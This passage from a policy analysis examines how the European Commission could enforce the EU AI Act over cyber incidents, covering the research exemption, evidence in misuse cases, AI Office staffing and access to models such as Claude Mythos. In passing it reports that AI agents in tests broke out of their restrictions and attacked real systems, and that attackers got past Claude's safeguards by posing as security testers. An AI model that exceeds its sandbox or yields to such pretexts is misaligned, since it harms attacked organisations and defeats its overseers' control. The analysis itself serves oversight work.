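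On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that a Commission spokesperson had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Opening proceedings would start the formal process that could lead to a fine, but it would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. The AI Office can evaluate a model without opening proceedings.

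Three campaign organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to go further. They wrote to EU leaders, with the support of two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, asking that the Commission follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### Whether the research exemption applies

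Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes a similar exclusion in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 25 extends the exemption to research aimed at a future product.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, calls the Hugging Face breach the most consequential AI security incident to date. Küsters concluded that Article 2(8) probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules. In October, lawyers made the same argument about testing in general, Constantin reported. Apollo Research, where Pistillo wrote the 2025 analysis of internal deployment, takes a position in between, arguing that the Act can apply once a company uses a model internally but exempts training and experiments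 before then. On that reading, a sandbox test of a model that nobody yet uses would be exempt.

The opposing view has support inside the Commission or close to it. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Bastians and Herbosch also considered the Hugging Face breach reportable.

The wording of Article 55 supports the view that providers' obligations apply before a model is released. It covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024), and the word "development" would seem to add very little if everything before release were exempt. In its guidelines, the Commission likewise expects providers to manage systemic risk from the start of the main training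 run. But a company could answer that "development" refers to mistakes in development whose effects appear after release, such as poisoned training data, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

According to Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The models attacked real systems, but the companies had planned simulated tests, so the argument that this exception applies is weak.

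The European DIGITAL SME Alliance has a better argument, which is that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, available in Europe, whose provider had duties under the Act. The exemption covers work on a model before release, so the strength of this argument depends on the model and the date. No court has ruled on any of these cases.

| Model | Status | Strength of the research exemption |
|---|---|---|
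| OpenAI's research model | Never intended for release | Strong, unless OpenAI also used the model for ordinary work |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Commercial product | Weak, if it was on the EU market by the time of the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Commercial product | Weak for any run after its release in the EU |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Limited to partners, but the same underlying model as the public Fable 5 | Weak for a run after Fable 5's release in June |
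| Anthropic's research model | Unreleased when Anthropic disclosed the breach | Strong |

The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on the models already on sale, and it could still use the research models as evidence. OpenAI's agents had bypassed their restrictions in May and June, so by July the company had reason to suspect that its commercial models might do the same, and it had a duty to assess that risk.

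Timing is another obstacle. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the summer breaches. Both companies could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct before that date. It could reply that a poor risk assessment is a continuing breach until the provider corrects it. A misleading answer to one of the autumn requests would be a new breach in any case.

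### What a case about misuse by customers would have to prove

The research exemption would rarely matter in a case about misuse by customers, because customers can normally misuse a model only after the provider has released it. Suppose that in 2027 a criminal uses a new model with systemic risk, on sale in the EU, to repeat the extortion of 17 organisations.

The Commission would have to connect the attack to a systemic risk, and 17 victims would probably not be enough. It would need evidence that many other people could do the same, such as the number of similar accounts the provider had banned, or a test in which the model repeated most of the campaign.

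The Commission would also have to prove that the provider had failed in its duty. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate the risk, not to prevent every attack, so the break-ins alone would prove little. The Commission would compare what the provider knew with what it did. In 2025, attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers, and Anthropic published this. A provider that released a new model without testing it against this tactic would be hard to defend. The case would be weak if the criminal had used an unknown trick that the provider blocked within days, or had stolen a careful customer's key that the provider quickly cancelled.

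To impose a fine, the Commission must show intent or negligence. Internal messages could settle this, for instance by showing that staff had warned that a filter was failing and managers had released the model anyway. Article 91 gives the Commission access to such messages if it needs them to assess compliance.

The Commission would not have to prove that the provider's failure caused the attack, because Article 101 penalises the breach of duty itself. This makes the Commission's task easier than a victim's in seeking compensation. The provider could still argue that the criminal would have used another company's model, but that would mainly affect how serious the Commission considered the breach, and so the size of the fine.

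Evidence would be harder to collect in a misuse case than in the test breaches, where each company had records of what its own agents had done. Victims hold part of the evidence, and Article 91 applies only to providers, so the Commission would need help from victims or national authorities.

An order to improve the safeguards would require less proof of past events than a fine. The AI Office could try the security-tester story on the model. If the story still worked, and the model then helped with a large attack, the Commission would have good grounds for "serious and substantiated concern" without establishing who had attacked whom. An order would also protect future victims sooner.

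The easiest case for the Commission to win would be over a provider's response to its requests for information. A provider that withheld records of the extortionist's account, or gave a misleading answer about its tests, could face the maximum fine even if the Commission never proved that the provider's safeguards were inadequate.

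## Staff, expertise and access that enforcement needs

The Commission can demand a provider's records and test its models, but it needs staff who can interpret the records and run the tests. In a cyber case, these staff have to understand both hacking and AI, and they may have only a few days to do the work.

### What a cyber case involves

| Task | People | Computing | Access | Legal authority |
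|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a Model Report critically | Hacking experts and statisticians | Very little | The report and the test results behind it | Article 91 |
| Repeat a test | Engineers who can build and run simulated networks | An isolated network, plus chips if the AI Office runs the weights itself | The model with its tools and as few refusals as possible | Article 92 |
| Examine logs | Incident investigators and data protection lawyers | Secure storage and search software | Records of requests and answers | Article 91 |
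| Use classified intelligence | Staff with security clearance | An approved network in a secure building | Reports from national agencies | Consent of the agency that supplied the report |
| Act within days | Investigators on call and lawyers | Tests that are ready to run | Accounts and contacts arranged in advance | Articles 91 to 93 |

If a Model Report states that a model failed all ten attempts at a simulated attack, a critical reader would check the time limits, the tools and any refusals, and notice that the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. This review needs no laboratory, but a lawyer without technical training could easily miss these points.

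Repeating the test takes much more preparation. The UK's AI Security Institute needed five months to prepare its hardest simulated network. A dozen typical attempts on it by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, so the main expense is paying the people who build the network. Computing costs more if the AI Office has to run an open-weight model itself. The example model with 400 billion parameters would fill the memory of ten 80-gigabyte chips.

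The quality of the test also depends on the access the Commission gets. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, argued in its comments on the Commission's draft procedure that the Commission's ability to detect systemic risks depends on the rules specifying certain kinds of access. The final regulation lists those kinds of access.

An investigation can involve too many logs for people to read. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins by its models. At five minutes each, one investigator would need 11,750 hours, or nearly 1,500 working days, to read them all. The AI Office would have to search by computer too, and it should write its own search, since Anthropic's missed one of the four incidents. The Commission can also interview a company's staff, which may be the quickest way to find out what a confusing log means.

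Classified intelligence can connect an account to a foreign government when nothing in the provider's records does. Commission staff need clearance from their home country to read the more sensitive material, and getting it can take months. The agency that supplied the intelligence also controls who else may see it, but a provider facing a fine has a right to see the case against it, so the intelligence is awkward to use as evidence. It is more useful as a lead. If an agency identifies a suspicious account, the AI Office can ask the provider for that account's ordinary records and build the case on those.

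The speed of enforcement depends on staffing as well as powers. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and someone who works 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760 of them. Having staff on call at home would be cheaper, but they would need access to the files and authority to send a request.

### The AI Office's staff and money

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures come from Henna Virkkunen's reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

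Other counts are close to hers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure for the unit in July, and the New York Times put it at about 40 in late September. The differences could come from vacancies or from whether the counts include temporary staff.

On 31 July the Commission announced 38 more people for the AI Office, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The safety unit would have nearly doubled if all of them had joined it, but two months later the New York Times still counted about 40 people there. Some of the 38 may belong to an earlier plan, reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025), to add 53 people for new responsibilities, including the central enforcement of rules on some AI systems.

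The AI Office is now responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Extra staff who check whether chatbots identify themselves as AI do not help with hacking cases.

The office has grown steadily from a low base. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, according to the European Business Review. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total at more than 125 in 2025, with plans to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. Those hires would have brought the total to at least 160, so either the office did not fill all the posts or people left. Some had already gone to the UK institute.

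Transformer also reported that the Commission had struggled to fill senior posts, including head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as the adviser.

The terms of employment may make it harder for the AI Office to hire hackers. A European Commission (2026) recruitment notice for the office, open until 8 September, offered one-year contracts that the office could extend to six years in total. A good hacker can earn far more at an AI company and may not want to move to Brussels for a one-year contract. If security clearance takes several months, a new recruit could also spend much of that year unable to read the most sensitive files.

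Little public information is available on the budget. Transformer reported a budget of €46.5 million for the AI Office and £100 million for the UK institute, roughly two and a half times as much. The two sums may not cover the same period, and the AI Office must also fund work unrelated to safety, such as promoting AI use.

The office buys some of its expertise from contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including cyber offence. Contractors can build tests that the office has no time to build itself, but its own staff still have to judge whether those tests are any good.

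### How much time forty people have

No public figure exists for how long the AI Office spends on a Model Report, but a simple illustration gives a sense of the workload. Suppose 12 providers each submit four reports or major updates a year, and each covers the four risks that the Code specifies:

12 × 4 × 4 = 192 risk analyses a year

Forty staff who each work 220 days provide:

40 × 220 = 8,800 person-days

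That leaves about 46 person-days for each analysis, before any investigation. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Analyses | Person-days available | Person-days per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 192 | 8,800 | 46 |
| 36 staff instead of 40 | 192 | 7,920 | 41 |
| Six reports per provider | 288 | 8,800 | 31 |
| Two investigations, each taking ten people half a year | 192 | 6,600 | 34 |
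| Half of all staff time goes to management, guidance and meetings | 192 | 4,400 | 23 |
| The last three combined | 288 | 2,200 | 8 |
| 160 staff | 192 | 35,200 | 183 |

Forty-six person-days is ample time to read a report and ask questions about it, but not enough to repeat the tests. The Code treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, so three people repeating one evaluation would use 60 person-days. In the combined case, the eight person-days would barely be enough to read the report carefully.

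A sensible regulator would spend less than the average time on many reports, because they will concern small updates or models that are no more dangerous than their predecessors. If the AI Office spent five days on each of 144 routine analyses, it would use 720 days and have 8,080 left for the other 48, or about 168 days each. Even if only half of the unit's time were available, it would still have about 77 days for each of those 48. Choosing which reports to examine closely would therefore help about as much as a large increase in staff, but the office must have enough expertise to tell which models are dangerous.

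### Testing bodies in Britain, America and the EU

*Expression of Interest*, a recruitment page for the cyber team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute as "the world's largest and best-funded team" working on advanced AI risks. The page is meant to attract applicants, but the institute's published tests support its reputation. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer in May that the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while the British body had a proven record. Law suggested that Anthropic may have wanted to give Mythos only to the best outside testers and to keep the risk of leaks and bureaucracy as low as possible.

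The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also relies mainly on agreements with developers. Unlike the AI Office, it has a way to obtain classified knowledge, because it has worked with the NSA and other national security agencies. In 2025 it tested downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on one of them were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their input than agents built on leading American models. The AI Office could also download and test any open-weight model.

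ENISA knows European networks and the authorities that defend them. Its job is to help organisations protect themselves, and it has no power over model providers.

| Body | Power over model providers | Experience of testing models for hacking ability | Main weakness in a misuse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand records and access to models | Few public results | Small safety unit |
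| UK AI Security Institute | None | Extensive | Needs the developer's cooperation for closed models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None of its own | Published tests of American and Chinese models | Needs cooperation, and its priorities can change with the administration |
| ENISA | None | Began testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 | Small agency with a defensive role |

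The AI Office has the strongest powers in this group but the least testing to show, partly because it is new and could not compel anyone to cooperate until August 2026.

### How the EU got access to Claude Mythos

The British institute tested Mythos Preview early on, but the Commission was still waiting for access in mid-May 2026 after four or five meetings with Anthropic, according to Schaefer. The decision was not entirely Anthropic's, because the White House opposed wider access on security grounds.

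OpenAI, by contrast, offered its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with briefings by its engineers. The offer was helpful, but it also gave OpenAI good publicity at a competitor's expense.

Pressure on Anthropic grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, calling for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing because of the short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

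Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model in late May. By early June, it was extending access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including NATO and the EU, according to Angeloni (2026) in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*. But before ENISA could use the model, the two sides still had to agree on how to guarantee "secure access" at the European end, a source told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

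According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one difficulty was how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while European bodies used the model. If ENISA used Mythos to look for flaws in a government network, its requests could reveal the network's weak points to a foreign company. Anthropic also had to worry that someone might steal ENISA's login details and use the model for attacks.

US export controls then cut off every foreign user's access to Mythos 5 for most of June. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access in September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026), five months after Anthropic announced the model and about three months after it offered access. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, The Next Web reported.

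ENISA got access to Mythos 5 for defensive use only and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider said the British institute did not have 5.1 either, so the EU was no longer behind on that version.

ENISA's testing of Mythos is a weak example of the AI Act at work, although The Next Web presented it as one of the first clear ones. ENISA got the model through negotiation and for a different purpose. Looking for flaws in European software shows ENISA how useful Mythos is to a defender, but the AI Office needs to know how much the model helps an attacker and whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop one. To find out, the AI Office can require access under Article 92 without asking to join a partner programme. The Commission has not announced using this power on Mythos.

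Article 92 does not, however, give defenders such as hospitals and electricity companies a right to use the model. Their access still depends on which partners the provider chooses and on the US government.

### The July 2026 Action Plan

The European Commission tried to address both problems in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented on 7 July. The measures most relevant to enforcement are a new evaluation capacity, guidance on access and a testing platform.

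The Commission will invite proposals to set up a European body or group of bodies that can test models before release, and the work must include cybersecurity. This evaluation capacity is due in 2027. Most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU, and the Commission wants to bring some of that expertise in. The new testers would measure what models can do, check whether providers' safeguards work, and warn the AI Office about new risks.

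Under the plan, these testers would help providers meet the Code's requirement for external evaluation and also support the AI Office's supervision of the same providers. This could save money, since one good test can serve both purposes. But if providers paid for the work, the testers would have a reason to please the companies they were helping to supervise. The Commission could avoid this by funding the testers from the EU budget, or by having providers pay into a common fund so that the testers do not negotiate payment with individual companies.

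The second measure is a "blueprint for structured access", due by the end of 2026. It will set out criteria for deciding which European organisations should get models with advanced cyber capabilities, how they must protect their access, and how providers can give early notice of new access programmes. It will also cover what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government cuts off access, as happened in June. The Commission will explore whether EU countries could buy access together.

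The blueprint is guidance, so it creates no new obligations for providers, and a company that wants to share its model only with American partners can ignore it. Its main value may be to remove excuses, because Anthropic and ENISA spent months negotiating terms, while the next company could start from terms the EU has already published.

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are to build the testing platform, also by the end of 2026. Critical infrastructure operators and public authorities will be able to try AI tools on simulated networks without endangering real ones. Participants bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, which favours those that already have a budget and access to a model.

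The platform is not meant for checking compliance with the AI Act because, according to the Commission, testing a tool for defenders and assessing the risk from a model take different skills and resources. The two kinds of test do support different conclusions, but they can use much of the same equipment. A simulated hospital network used to test whether an AI tool can detect an intruder could also be used to test whether a model can break in. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit and would do well to borrow this equipment.

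The plan also mentions €200 million for research into AI and cybersecurity by the end of the current EU budget period. This money is for developing defensive technology, not for hiring people to supervise providers.

### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

Until the new capacity exists, evaluators that providers hire will do much of the independent testing. The Code requires these evaluators to be qualified and independent, and the AI Office has begun to work out what those terms mean.

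The office presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. It had selected 20 organisations, of which 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The workshop report, published on 21 October, describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject, such as hacking, and how to test models for systemic risk. They should also be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

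The participants liked the general idea but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which the Office may change as the field develops, so a provider cannot rely on a good score indefinitely.

Financial independence is the hardest part. A small testing company may get most of its income from two or three developers, because nobody else needs its services. It also depends on those developers for access, and may expect to lose both the income and the access if its reports are too harsh. It would help to limit the share of income that can come from any one developer, and to prohibit auditors' fees from depending on the result, as Illinois does.

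Strict standards for evaluators could reduce independent testing because there are so few evaluators. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of people qualified to test the most capable models as even smaller than the AI Office's own safety staff. If the scoring system disqualified half of the existing firms, more providers could skip independent testing under the Code's exception for cases where no qualified evaluator is available. The AI Office could start by requiring little experience but setting strict rules on conflicts of interest, since new firms can gain experience, while firms that depend on providers have little reason to change.

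The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) states that the scoring system does not apply to experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. Those experts come under separate rules on independence, but the same few specialists will be in demand for both roles.

### The dispute over capacity

Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, has complained about the AI Office's resources since at least 2024, when he called for more than 200 staff. He pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field. He belongs to the same party as Commission President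 Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition politics.

According to Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain in their open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask for the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about computing power and test results. CEPS had argued in June that the AI Office should be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house, without relying on developers' statements.

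Computing power is the easier of the two to check. Suppose a provider declares that it used 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model, just below the threshold for systemic risk. Its cloud invoices show that it rented 10,000 chips for 40 days, and its engineering records show that each ran at half of its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Forty days is about 3.46 million seconds, so:

10,000 × (0.5 × 989 × 10¹²) × (3.46 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

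That is nearly twice what the provider declared. The provider might have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments, which do not count. But one engineer could find the discrepancy in a few days using documents that the Commission can already demand. Checking a hacking score takes access to the model, a suitable test and several weeks of specialist work.

The Commission replies that it has the staff and legal powers it needs. Virkkunen told Müller that the safety unit's staff are mostly technical, that ENISA supports the Commission, and that complying with requests for information and access to models would become mandatory in August. The Commission has since added staff and set up the Scientific Panel, whose members serve two-year terms. In the autumn Virkkunen called the Act a strong basis for dealing with AI agents and said the EU would keep enforcing it.

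Signatories must send samples of their test results and any external evaluations, and a false answer to a formal request can lead to a large fine, so the critics go too far if they suggest that providers can declare whatever they like. Voss's comparison with online platforms is also imperfect, because the team that supervises platforms is responsible for more companies.

The Commission's answer mostly covers powers and headcount, and it omits how many claims the AI Office has checked. The office could settle much of the argument, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing yearly counts of the Model Reports it received, the tests it repeated and the results that differed from the provider's.

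### Ways to add capacity

The most direct remedy is to hire more people. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that also signed the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. In the workload illustration, 160 staff could spend 183 person-days on each analysis, enough to repeat many of the tests. The 2030 date is a weakness of the recommendation, because the leading models have improved greatly in a single year. Recruitment also helps little if experienced staff leave when their contracts run out, so longer contracts for a few dozen specialists might help more than a hundred new temporary posts.

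Accredited evaluators could add capacity sooner, since they already have the tools and could take over routine repeat testing. But they cannot replace the AI Office in the other parts of a cyber case, because they will not normally see classified intelligence or customers' logs and cannot give providers orders. Whoever hires them also needs enough expertise to notice a poor test.

Fees on providers would fund the additional staff. Suppose 120 more staff cost €125,000 each per year, or €15 million in total. If 12 providers split this equally, each would pay €1.25 million, about 0.006% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The EU already charges very large online platforms for their supervision, and drug companies' fees fund most of the European Medicines Agency's work.

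The EU caps its platform fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI developer can have billions in revenue and still make a loss, so a fee on model providers should depend on revenue or computing power. Meta and TikTok challenged their platform fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting those fees because the Commission had set the method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The AI Act contains no fee for model providers, so the EU would have to amend it to charge one.

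A regulator paid by the industry it oversees may be too lenient. That risk is smaller when the law fixes the fee and companies cannot switch to another regulator. It is much greater for an evaluator that a provider chooses and pays directly.

Countries could also share the testing. The AI Office already belongs to an international network, coordinated by the UK institute, that develops common methods for evaluating models. In the autumn Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. If Britain already has a good simulated company network, the EU gains little by building a similar one. It could instead simulate something else, perhaps a European hospital or railway, and exchange that simulation for Britain's.

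Angeloni argues that the European Central Bank should lead the checks on banks' defences against models like Mythos, because uncoordinated national efforts would be the worst response to a threat to the whole European system. The same reasoning applies to testing the models. Twenty-seven small national teams would compete for the same few specialists, and each would have to negotiate its own access.

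Legal constraints limit how far the Commission can rely on shared results. The British institute's agreements with developers may restrict what it can pass on. To base a fine on a British test, the Commission would have to let the provider see and challenge the evidence, and the institute might then lose the trust that gets it early access. The Commission could instead use the British result as a reason to look more closely, then repeat the key part of the test under Article 92. It would need a few people who can run such a test on their own and a secure place to do it. The evaluation capacity planned for 2027 could provide both.
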